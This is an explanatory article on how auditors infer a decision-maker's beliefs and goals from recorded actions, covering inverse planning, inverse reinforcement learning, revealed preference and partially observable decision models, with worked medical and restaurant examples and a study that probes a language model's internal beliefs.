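# Inferring Decision-Makers' Beliefs and Goals from Their Actions to Audit Decisions

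## What does an auditor learn by inferring beliefs and goals?

Reviewers of judges, doctors and automated systems usually work from records, which show the facts of each case, the decision, and sometimes what happened next. The records seldom show what the decision-maker believed or was trying to achieve. Several disciplines have methods for inferring these beliefs and goals from the decisions. The auditor starts with a theory of how beliefs and goals produce actions, then uses it to find the beliefs and goals that would best explain the actions observed. Psychologists call this inverse planning. Computer scientists use a closely related method called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and economists have long used a similar one called revealed preference.

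Suppose a doctor decides against a prostate biopsy for a patient who is found to have cancer two years later. In an outcome audit, the auditor would note that the doctor missed a cancer, but that alone is a poor guide because a sound decision under uncertainty sometimes ends badly. In a rule audit, the auditor uses the doctor's other cases to work out which patients get a biopsy. If the doctor orders one whenever the risk of cancer is at least 25%, the auditor can compare that rule with a guideline or check that it is the same for patients of every race. In an audit of beliefs and goals, the auditor also tries to find out why the doctor uses a 25% threshold. The doctor may know the risks exactly and think biopsies are unpleasant enough to avoid below that level, or may think cancer is rarer than it is.

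An auditor needs to know whether a bad decision came from a false belief or a wrong goal because the remedies differ. A false belief calls for information, such as a risk calculator or regular reports of what the pathologists found. If the decision-maker has the facts right but wants the wrong thing, information does little, and the institution has to change the incentives, retrain the person or system, or hand the decision to someone else. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to test language models that make medical diagnoses. One prompt gives the model the correct probability that the patient is ill. Another tells it how to weigh a missed illness against a false alarm. The researchers calculate how much each prompt should help if it changed only the model's beliefs or only its goals, and compare that with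 its actual effect.

Knowing the motive also helps with prediction. A rule that describes behaviour under present conditions may no longer hold when those conditions change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the methods in economics and computer science, gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that there is almost no past data on the effects of a lower tax. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated their choices under other rates.

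An auditor's files should record inferred motives separately from observations. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026), which concerns AI agents acting for customers, proposes a "decision receipt" with separate entries for the agent's action, the preferences the customer supplied, the agent's own inferences and the outcome the customer confirmed. The receipt is a prototype, and the paper does not measure whether it improves an analyst's decisions.

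### How beliefs and goals become choices

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, links motives to actions. Here, a belief is a probability that the decision-maker assigns to some fact or outcome, and a utility is a number for how much the decision-maker values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's believed probability. Under orthodox theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility.

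The encyclopedia's example is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when it might rain. Without an umbrella, the walk is very comfortable if it stays dry and miserable if it rains. With one, it is comfortable either way. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 0 and 7, a walker who puts the chance of rain at p expects 10(1 − p) without the umbrella and 7 with it, and so leaves it at home when p is below 30%. Doubling all the utilities, or adding five to each, would not change the walker's choice. An auditor can therefore learn from choices how the gaps between utilities compare, but not their absolute size.

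Few people calculate like this, and those who do make mistakes. The planner is the process that turns beliefs and utilities into behaviour, errors and biases included. It produces a policy, which is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, treat the auditor's task as running the planner in reverse. They point out that an auditor who assumes nothing about the planner, beliefs or utilities can infer nothing useful. However, an auditor who assumes a perfect planner will interpret every mistake as an unusual preference.

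Softmax choice is the usual compromise. The decision-maker tends to choose the better action but sometimes slips, and costly slips are rarer than cheap ones. In symbols, where EU is expected utility and the sum runs over all available actions:

P(action a) = exp(β × EU(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × EU(a′))

The number β measures how consistently a decision-maker picks the action with higher utility. If one of two actions is better by one unit of utility, a decision-maker with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it about 95% of the time. With β = 0, the decision-maker picks each action half the time.

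Economists and computer scientists share this formula but sometimes interpret it differently. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, the decision-maker makes no mistakes, and the choices look random only because the decision-maker saw things that the observer did not. An early Bayesian version of IRL treats the same randomness as error. This difference matters to an auditor because a doctor who departs from the usual pattern may have been careless, or may have noticed something about the patient that was never recorded.

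### Working backwards from a path

Bayes' rule does the reversing. The auditor gives each candidate explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance that this explanation would have produced the observed actions, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Many decisions come in sequences, where each action changes the situation for the next. The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. A discount factor often gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

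In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) had sixteen volunteers watch a small figure move through mazes and rate which of three marked goals, A, B or C, it was heading for. The state is the figure's position together with the walls and goals. The figure can stay put or move one square in any of eight directions, and each step carries a small penalty until it arrives, so a good planner takes the shortest path. In some mazes, an unbroken wall forced the figure to walk round whether it was heading for A or B, and the volunteers rated the two about equally likely until it had passed the wall. In other mazes, a gap in the wall gave a short cut to B. When the figure ignored the gap and walked round, the volunteers rated B less likely early on. For illustration, leave C aside and suppose that A and B start out equally likely, and that the figure walks round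 90% of the time if it is heading for A and 20% of the time if it is heading for B. Seeing it walk round then raises the probability of A from 50% to 82%.

That inference assumes the figure knew about the gap. Baker and colleagues made the same assumption in every model they tested. Without it, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker receives observations that are evidence about the state instead of seeing the state itself. It acts on a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and revises that belief as observations arrive. The figure may then have taken the long way round because it wanted B and did not know there was a short cut. Jarrett and colleagues therefore split the decision-maker into a rule that turns observations into beliefs and a rule that turns beliefs into actions, either of which can be faulty.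 Most decisions worth auditing are partially observable, especially medical ones, since a doctor has to infer the state of a tumour from a blood test and a scan.

### Two doctors and one threshold

A single yes-or-no choice is enough to show how stubborn the ambiguity can be. Let p be the doctor's belief that a patient has cancer, B the gain from a biopsy on a patient who has it, and C the cost of a biopsy on a patient who does not. Ordering the biopsy brings an expected gain of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The doctor should order it when the gain is at least as large as the cost, which rearranges to

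p ÷ (1 − p) ≥ C ÷ B

The left-hand side is the odds of cancer. A probability of 25%, for example, is odds of one to three. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009), a teaching note for medical students, converts the threshold odds C/B into a threshold probability of C/(B + C). This kind of reasoning has been in the medical literature since at least 1980, when *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* derived the probabilities of disease at which a physician should move from doing nothing to testing, and from testing to treatment.

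An auditor can infer someone's goals from the level of risk at which they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if told that his risk of cancer was 20% or more, and would otherwise refuse. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The calculation works because he has been told his risk, so his belief is known and only his values need to be inferred.

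Modest differences in the threshold affect how many biopsies are avoided and how many cancers are missed. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* tested a model that predicts a patient's risk of clinically significant prostate cancer, and compared it with an older cut-off rule. With a threshold of 25%, the model avoided 44 biopsies and missed no more significant cancers than the old rule did. At 30%, it avoided 65 biopsies and missed six more significant cancers than the old rule. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% therefore spares another 21 people a biopsy, but six of them have clinically significant cancer.

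Now suppose an auditor knows each patient's true risk but not what the doctor believed. Doctor 1 knows the true odds and has B = 3C, so this doctor orders a biopsy when the odds reach one to three. Doctor 2 believes the odds are half what they really are and has B = 6C, so this doctor orders a biopsy when the *believed* odds reach one to six, which is when the *true* odds reach one to three.

| True risk, which Doctor 1 believes | What Doctor 2 believes | Doctor 1 (acts from 25%) | Doctor 2 (acts from 14.3%) |
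|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | no biopsy | no biopsy |
| 20% | 11.1% | no biopsy | no biopsy |
| 25% | 14.3% | biopsy | biopsy |
| 40% | 25% | biopsy | biopsy |

Both doctors order a biopsy exactly when the true risk is at least 25%. Records from ten thousand more patients would give a more precise estimate of that threshold but still not tell the doctors apart. A third doctor who doubled the true odds and had B = 1.5C would fit the same records. The choices determine only B/C multiplied by the factor by which the doctor distorts the odds. Beliefs and utilities trade off in this way well beyond medicine. The ambiguity is worse if there are no limits on what a decision-maker may value. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that one can explain any behaviour, without mentioning beliefs, by supposing that the agent values doing whatever it did.

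If the doctors made softmax errors, their records would differ a little. At a true risk of 50%, Doctor 1 sees an advantage of C in doing the biopsy, and Doctor 2 sees an advantage of four-thirds of C, so with equal β and equal C Doctor 2 would err less often. But an auditor who inferred a false belief from that difference would be relying on the exact shape of the assumed noise, which is one of the least trustworthy parts of the model.

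The doctors begin to decide differently when the hospital gives both of them an accurate risk calculator. Doctor 1 carries on as before, but Doctor 2, with beliefs corrected, starts ordering biopsies at a true risk of one in seven, or about 14%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the hospital wants. If it regards a missed cancer as six times as bad as a needless biopsy, the calculator has corrected Doctor 2's decisions, and Doctor 1 still needs to be persuaded to give missed cancers more weight. If the hospital's ratio is three to one, both doctors were already deciding correctly, and the calculator has made Doctor 2's decisions worse, because the false belief had been offsetting an excessive fear of missing cancer. An auditor who had examined only the outcomes or the decision rule would not have predicted these effects.

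### Where the methods come from

The philosopher Frank Ramsey faced the same problem in 1926, when he wanted to measure how strongly people believe things from their choices alone. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs his solution. Ramsey first looked for a proposition whose truth the person does not care about, such as that a coin lands heads. Someone who prefers sun to snow, but does not mind whether heads brings sun and tails snow or the reverse, must think heads and tails equally likely. The person's preferences among gambles on the coin then reveal their utilities, which can be used to work out their other beliefs. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave conditions under which a person's preferences determine a single set of probabilities. Both methods need the person's ranking of a large and varied collection of gambles, some of which nobody could ever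 offer. Hospital records do not contain such a ranking, and whether a patient has cancer cannot serve as Ramsey's neutral proposition because the doctor cares about the answer.

Economists mostly inferred preferences alone. Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference in 1938 with consumers' purchases. By Rawat and Rust's account, Daniel McFadden put choice between discrete options into softmax form in 1973, and Rust extended the approach to sequences of decisions in 1987. Computer scientists came to the problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell tried to recover the reward function behind observed optimal behaviour, and found that a large set of reward functions fits any one policy. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), studies of preference had typically dealt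 with one-off choices, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) dealt with decisions in many steps. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum then applied the mathematics to human observers, and found that inverse planning predicted quite accurately how people infer one another's goals. Much work on IRL has aimed to copy an expert or recommend a route, and any reward function that yields the right behaviour is enough for that. Jarrett and colleagues wanted instead to understand the decision-maker. Auditors have the same aim, so it matters a good deal to them which of the many possible explanations is true.

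## How are goals and false beliefs inferred from a sequence of actions?

In their maze experiment, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum assumed that the figure knew where every wall and gap was. An auditor can seldom assume that a doctor or a judge is so well informed. To allow for false beliefs, the auditor pairs each possible goal with each possible belief, which makes the list of possible explanations longer.

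The auditor gives each pair a starting probability, or prior, and solves the planning problem as someone with that goal and that belief would have seen it. Softmax choice and Bayes' rule then work as before, with one factor for each action taken:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(action 1 | goal, belief) × P(action 2 | goal, belief) × …

The algorithm in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of goal and starting state and gives each a weight equal to its prior probability. After each new action, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that action under that combination. The agent in that algorithm knows its surroundings, but the same calculation works when each combination also includes a belief. If the decision-maker learns along the way, the belief has to change too, and the formula in *Adaptive Social Learning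 using Theory of Mind* (2025) has a separate belief for each moment.

### The noodle shop and the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studied the choices of imaginary diners in a small neighbourhood of restaurants. A simpler example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic.

A person walks past a noodle shop and eats at a café further on. Before seeing this, the auditor thinks the person equally likely to prefer either place, and puts the chance that the person believes the noodle shop is shut at 10%. Someone who prefers the café walks past the noodle shop 90% of the time. So does someone who prefers noodles but thinks the shop is shut. Someone who prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open walks past only 10% of the time, by mistake. (With β = 1, softmax choice gives 90% and 10% when one option is better by about 2.2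 units of utility.)

| Prefers | Thinks the noodle shop is | Prior | Chance of walking past | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| café | open | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.75 |
| café | shut | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| noodles | open | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.083 |
| noodles | shut | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.083 |

Adding the two café rows gives an 83% probability that the person prefers the café. An auditor who assumed everyone knew the shop was open would have put it at 90%. The walk is also weak evidence that the person thinks the shop is shut, raising the probability of that belief from 10% to 17%.

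If the auditor instead starts with a 50% probability that the person believed the shop was shut, the same walk gives the café a probability of only 0.64. An auditor who reports 0.83 is therefore relying on a guess about how common the false belief is, and should show how the result changes with that guess.

Watching for longer does not settle which place the person prefers. If they walk past the noodle shop every day for a month, without changing their belief about whether it is open, the auditor can rule out a noodle-lover who thinks it is open. But a café-lover and a noodle-lover who thinks it is shut would walk past equally often, so the records cannot distinguish them. The probability that the person prefers the café therefore levels off at 0.91 with the first prior and 0.67 with the second.

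### Do people explain behaviour in the same way?

The diners in the original paper can be tempted as well as mistaken. Evans and colleagues modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A "sophisticated" diner foresees this reversal and plans around it, while a "naive" diner doesn't foresee it. A complete hypothesis about a diner has five parts: utilities, beliefs, type (naive, sophisticated or not subject to temptation), discounting strength k, and the amount of softmax noise. They gave each part a uniform prior, divided the continuous ones into a grid, and computed the posterior by going through every combination.

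They concentrated on two walks. In one, the diner sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A naive diner would do this if they valued the café more than the doughnuts, which explains why they set off towards it, but not so much more that the doughnuts didn't tempt them. In the other walk, the diner reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. This could be a sophisticated diner avoiding temptation. But the longer route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed in one version of the problem, so perhaps the diner wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. This diner would have falsely believed that a closed shop was open, the reverse of the belief in the table, but the false belief again hides a liking for noodles.

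The researchers then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the diner had accurate information and had already seen the diner go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories. For each walk, people and the model agreed on the three leading explanations, and both rated false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The model rated temptation low because a tempted diner would take these walks only if the utilities fell within a narrow range, and would otherwise walk somewhere else.

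In the third experiment, 50 people saw a diner end up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. Counting visits would suggest that the diner prefers doughnuts. The model gave the café a probability of 59%, and 54% of the people chose it, with a margin of error of seven points. The people's split is too close to even to show that they favour the café, but it suggests that many of them did not simply count visits.

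These results show that the model's inferences about motives roughly match people's, but not that either are correct. The diners were imaginary, so there were no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work. Auditors have a particular reason to want one, because a method that reproduces people's intuitions about motives may also reproduce their mistakes.

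### Maximum entropy and the smooth Bellman equation

A diner choosing among three or four restaurants has few possible goals, and a computer can check them all. But the reward function of a taxi driver choosing routes through a city may have dozens of unknown numbers. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ziebart and colleagues developed between 2008 and 2010, is a standard way to estimate them.

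The analyst describes each journey by a few totals, such as miles on main roads, number of left turns and minutes in traffic. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of these totals, and the task is to find the weights. Many policies would produce the same average totals as the real driver. Maximum-entropy IRL picks the most random of them, so that the analyst assumes no pattern in the behaviour beyond what the totals require. This policy is softmax choice, and the same calculation gives the reward weights.

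A computer starts with a guess at the weights, works out how a driver with those weights would behave, and compares the simulated driver's totals with the real driver's. If the real driver spends more miles on main roads, the weight on main roads goes up. The process stops when the totals match. Rawat and Rust explain that the resulting weights also make the driver's recorded actions most probable. Ziebart's group tried the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes kept out of the training data.

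The 2008 version could mislead an auditor because it measured the randomness of whole journeys, including the part due to luck. Where outcomes are uncertain, this makes the simulated decision-maker favor risk. The 2010 version measures only the randomness in the choices.

When decisions come in sequence, the value of an action includes whatever it makes possible later. Two equations express this:

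Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Q is the value of taking an action now, and V is the value of being in a state. The first sum runs over the possible next states and the second over the available actions. The probability of each action is given by the earlier softmax formula, with Q in place of expected utility. In the smooth Bellman equation, V depends on the Q of every action, and most strongly on the largest, whereas in the ordinary Bellman equation V is the largest Q, because a perfect planner always takes the best action.

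Economists arrived at the same equations through dynamic discrete choice, which models sequential decisions where part of each action's reward is hidden from the researcher. Rawat and Rust show that the smooth Bellman equation and softmax choice follow if these hidden parts are independent from one decision to the next and follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. Economists who average over the hidden rewards therefore fit the same formula to the same data as computer scientists who look for the most random policy.

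Suppose a state offers two actions with values of 1 and 0, and β = 1. The ordinary Bellman equation values the state at 1, as does the early Bayesian form of IRL, which adds softmax errors only after computing values. The smooth equation gives 1.31. Economists interpret the extra 0.31 as the benefit of having a choice, since the hidden part of the reward will sometimes favour the second action. In maximum-entropy IRL, it is a bonus for acting randomly, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about randomness for its own sake. The diners of Evans and colleagues expect to keep making mistakes and get no bonus for randomness, so they would value the state at only 0.73. These differences disappear in a single decision, but over a long sequence, two auditors who assume different versions can infer different rewards from the same records.

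The shared formula lets researchers in each field use the other's statistical methods. An auditor needs to know how precise an estimated reward is, and classical econometrics has methods for calculating this when the reward function has a simple, fixed form. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) addresses the harder case where the models of behaviour, reward and dynamics are flexible.

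The decision-maker planned using its own beliefs about the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), but researchers usually substitute the frequencies in the data. This assumes that the decision-maker's beliefs matched those frequencies, which economists call rational expectations. According to Rawat and Rust, "model-free" IRL makes the same assumption even though it never estimates P, because it works directly from the observed transitions. An auditor who uses either method without modification therefore assumes that the decision-maker was not mistaken about what its actions would do.

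### False beliefs about what actions do

The diner who wanted noodles was wrong about a fact. A decision-maker can also be right about the whole situation but wrong about how it will respond to an action, like a doctor who reads the chart accurately but overestimates a drug's effect. A decision-maker's beliefs about the effects of actions are called its subjective dynamics. To allow for such mistakes, the auditor replaces the real P in the smooth Bellman equation with the P the decision-maker believes, and estimates that P along with the reward.

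*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) describes SERD, a method that estimates the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics together. For each recorded step, SERD calculates the probability that the decision-maker would choose that action, which depends on the reward and the believed dynamics. It also calculates the probability that the world would respond as it did, which depends only on the real dynamics. The algorithm adjusts the reward and both sets of dynamics to make the whole record as probable as possible.

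When goals and beliefs are estimated together, people's choices can provide information about actions nobody took. If an experienced walker always goes round a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if no attempt to cross it was recorded. Herman and colleagues tested this with a simulated traveller on a map made from a satellite image. A step in the intended direction succeeded 80% of the time in open country and 30% of the time in forest. SERD needed far fewer journeys than two rival methods to predict the traveller's behaviour well. However, the researchers assumed that the traveller knew the true odds, so the experiment does not show that SERD can detect false beliefs, although its formulation allows for them.

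Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, looked for false beliefs directly and split the problem in two to make it easier. They first watched people perform tasks with known goals and searched for the dynamics under which those people's actions would have been nearly optimal. They could then hold these dynamics fixed and infer the reward in new tasks.

A single known task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person is always trying to reach the same place, their actions fit the absurd theory that they believe every action leads straight there. Using several tasks rules this theory out, because one set of beliefs has to explain movement towards several destinations. The researchers also tried a second restriction, under which a person may confuse the effects of one action with those of another but cannot expect an outcome that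 no available action could produce.

In simulations, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning learned the wrong rewards from users with false beliefs, but learned accurate ones once it used the dynamics those users believed in. A variant of SERD that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Some of that gap is presumably because the two-step method was given the goals in its first step, rather than because its algorithm was better. Reddy and colleagues say their own method can in principle work without known rewards, but that the correct dynamics are then usually too difficult to learn.

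They also tested the method on twelve people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the dynamics that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game. The researchers then built an assistant that computed where each key press would have taken the craft under the believed dynamics, then fired the thrusters to take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

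This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held the beliefs attributed to them. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. Reddy and colleagues point out that someone may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. The method would attribute a false belief to that person too. An auditor using it to review a doctor's decisions might therefore prescribe training when the doctor needed more time.

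Games suit this approach because everyone knows what the players want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that also relied on a known goal. Its researchers assumed that servers want only to win the game, so they could infer how servers believed each serve direction affected their chances. They attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Auditors can rarely take the goal of a decision in a hospital or court as given.

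### Why high reward looks like optimism

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to estimating reward and beliefs together and explained why the two are hard to tell apart. To fit an expert's choices, an algorithm has to make the expert's actions look better than the alternatives. It can do this by raising the reward for the states those actions lead to, or by changing the believed dynamics so that the actions seem to lead to states that already have a high value. The choices alone don't favour either method, and the algorithm does some of both. Belief and utility offset each other, as they did for the two doctors who ordered the same biopsies.

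Their solution is to regularise the estimate, which means adding a penalty that steers it away from implausible answers. The penalty here is a prior on the expert's beliefs. For each recorded step, the algorithm adds up

log P(action | state) + λ × log P̂(next state | state, action)

and looks for the reward and beliefs that make the average as large as possible. P̂ stands for the believed dynamics. The first term rewards an explanation that predicts the expert's choices. The second rewards beliefs that predict what really happened next, and λ sets how much this counts. With λ near zero, the expert may believe almost anything. With a large λ, the algorithm assumes that the expert understood the world well.

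The researchers tested three values of λ on a five-by-five grid, where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one and could not move diagonally. They expressed the estimated reward as probabilities over the squares, so a perfect answer would put 100% on the goal. With λ = 0.001, the algorithm put 21% on the goal and gave high rewards to some distant squares. It also wrongly inferred that the expert believed diagonal moves were possible, mostly towards the goal. With λ = 0.5, the goal's share rose to 43%, the remaining reward was on nearby squares, and the algorithm inferred fewer diagonal moves. Raising λ to 10 reduced these moves further, but the goal's share was 41%.

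The prior helped because this expert did understand the grid. The same prior can mislead an auditor who is looking for false beliefs. If a doctor overrates a drug, a large λ will lead the auditor to infer strange values instead of a mistaken belief. With a small λ, the auditor may infer false beliefs that the decision-maker doesn't hold, like the imaginary short cuts. The choices alone can't show which λ is right, so the auditor needs other evidence of how well informed the decision-maker is. Wei and colleagues mainly wanted a policy that performs well, and their algorithms beat the alternatives in six of nine simulated robot tasks. They leave priors suited to biased decision-makers for future work.

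### Newer approaches

Solving a planning problem for every hypothesis takes a lot of computation, and several papers from 2025 try to avoid this. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates how probable an action would be for someone with a given goal and belief, and Bayes' rule uses these estimates to calculate how probable each goal and belief is given the observed actions. The auditor doesn't have to write a planner, but the inference then depends on how well the language model predicts what people do.

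*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs, each a guess at the routine a person is following. Bayesian inference weights the programs by how well they predict the person's actions so far, with a small allowance for error. Such a program can forecast the next action without separating what the person wants from what they believe. An auditor could then describe the decision rule better, but still not know the reason for it.

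*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards without assuming how the decision-maker plans. It trains a model to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples for which the reward is already known. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, new cases have to resemble the training examples, and an auditor of judges would first need a collection of judges whose real goals were beyond dispute.

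Other recent work concentrates on beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure for recovering a model of the environment from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent. The recovered model describes how the environment actually works, within some margin of error, and recovering the model that the agent itself plans with requires further assumptions about the agent's consistency. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers separate rewards for several interacting agents. It estimates their beliefs from their behaviour, then uses those beliefs to infer rewards, and leaves joint inference to future work. It also warns that behaviour provides little evidence about rewards in situations the agents never entered, where the estimates depend mostly on the analyst's modelling choices.

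An auditor can try to measure an AI system's beliefs without relying on its actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to infer the model's beliefs about where it was and whether it had the key. They inferred its values separately, by fitting a softmax choice rule to its moves. They could then calculate the belief–action gap, which is how much worse each move was than the best one available, given those beliefs and values.

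The gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it could reason first. But the probes located the model less precisely after it had reasoned, so a more precise representation of its position does not seem to explain the smaller gap. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. An auditor who saw only the moves might well have inferred that the model had a false belief about the wall.

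The size of the gap between belief and action is less certain than these cases. On states kept out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible moves. Because the values fit so loosely, some of the apparent gap may come from errors in them. In addition, a probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it to decide.

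## How is a decision-maker modelled who sees only part of the situation?

Doctors, judges and lenders rarely see the fact that matters most to their decisions. A doctor sees symptoms and test results instead of the disease. A judge setting bail does not know whether the defendant will return to court, and a lender does not know whether the borrower will repay. Most methods in the previous section assume that the decision-maker can see the current state, so an auditor who applied them to a cancer clinic would have to assume that the doctor could see the tumour.

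When the state is hidden, the decision-maker acts on a belief that changes with each new observation, so the auditor needs the whole history of a case. Two patients may have identical scans today and still need different treatment, because one has already had three worrying tests.

### From one test to the next

A belief b gives a probability b(s) to each state s that the patient might be in. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

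b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum runs over the states the patient might have been in before. T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and it updates the belief for possible changes in the patient's state. O is the probability of getting result z from a patient in state s′, and it adjusts the belief for the new evidence.

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, simulated a clinic where this takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Patients either have a disease or do not, and their condition does not change during testing, so T drops out. The test is poor: healthy patients test negative 60% of the time, and so do 40% of diseased ones. A doctor who starts at 50% and gets a negative result should put the chance that the patient is healthy at

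(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

A second negative result raises this to

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69%

Now suppose the doctor overrates the test and thinks that only 20% of diseased patients test negative. The same results lead this doctor to different beliefs.

| Results so far | Chance of health, from the test's real accuracy | What the doctor believes |
|---|---|---|
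| none | 50% | 50% |
| negative | 60% | 75% |
| negative, negative | 69% | 90% |
| negative, positive | 50% | 60% |

If the doctor usually declares patients healthy after two negative results, an auditor who relies on the test's real accuracy will infer that the doctor needs to be between 60% and 69% sure, which looks careless. The doctor in fact needs to be between 75% and 90% sure. The doctor is fairly careful but wrong about how often the test misses disease, and learning the correct rate might be enough to fix the problem.

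### Estimating beliefs and boundaries together

Hüyük's group designed a method called INTERPOLE, first presented in 2021, to detect mistakes like this one. The analyst supplies the records and lists the possible states, actions and test results. INTERPOLE then estimates T, O and the starting belief as the decision-maker sees them, all of which may differ from reality. It also estimates a rule that leads from beliefs to actions. Each action a has a point μ(a) in the space of possible beliefs, and

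P(action a | belief b) = exp(−η × ‖b − μ(a)‖²) ÷ Σ exp(−η × ‖b − μ(a′)‖²)

where ‖b − μ(a)‖ is the distance from the belief to the point, and η measures consistency, as β did in softmax choice. The doctor is most likely to take the action whose point is nearest. The points therefore divide the space into regions, one for each action, with boundaries halfway between neighbouring points. When there are only two states, the space is a line from 0% to 100%. If "declare healthy" sits at 100% and "test again" at 80%, the doctor switches from one to the other at 90%. With three states the space is a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one of them.

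Such boundaries can fill gaps in official guidance. A guideline may tell doctors to order a further test if the risk of disease is "significant" without giving a figure. INTERPOLE can estimate from doctors' records how they work out the risk and what level they treat as significant.

The fitting method resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for data with a missing part, which here is each patient's true condition. The algorithm starts with a guess at all the parameters. It then uses the full record, including later visits, to calculate how probable each condition was at each visit. Next, it adjusts the parameters to make the doctor's actions and the test results more probable. It repeats these last two steps until it finds no further improvement.

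Hüyük and colleagues emphasise that the estimated O need not match the test's real accuracy. However, the same O has to account for both the doctor's actions and the results patients got, so the results bring the estimated beliefs closer to reality, much as the penalty used by Wei, Zeng and colleagues did. For a doctor who is badly mistaken, the O that best explains the actions differs from the O that best explains the results.

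In a simulation of 1,000 cases with the doctor who overrates the test, the actions were informative enough to infer the doctor's beliefs closely. The researchers measured the mismatch between the doctor's real beliefs and the inferred ones, where zero is a perfect match. INTERPOLE scored 0.0038, while three rival methods that assume the doctor understands the test scored between 0.083 and 0.085. INTERPOLE also put the doctor's threshold at about 90%, whereas one of the rivals put it at about 70%. These two percentages are the table's figures for a pair of negative results.

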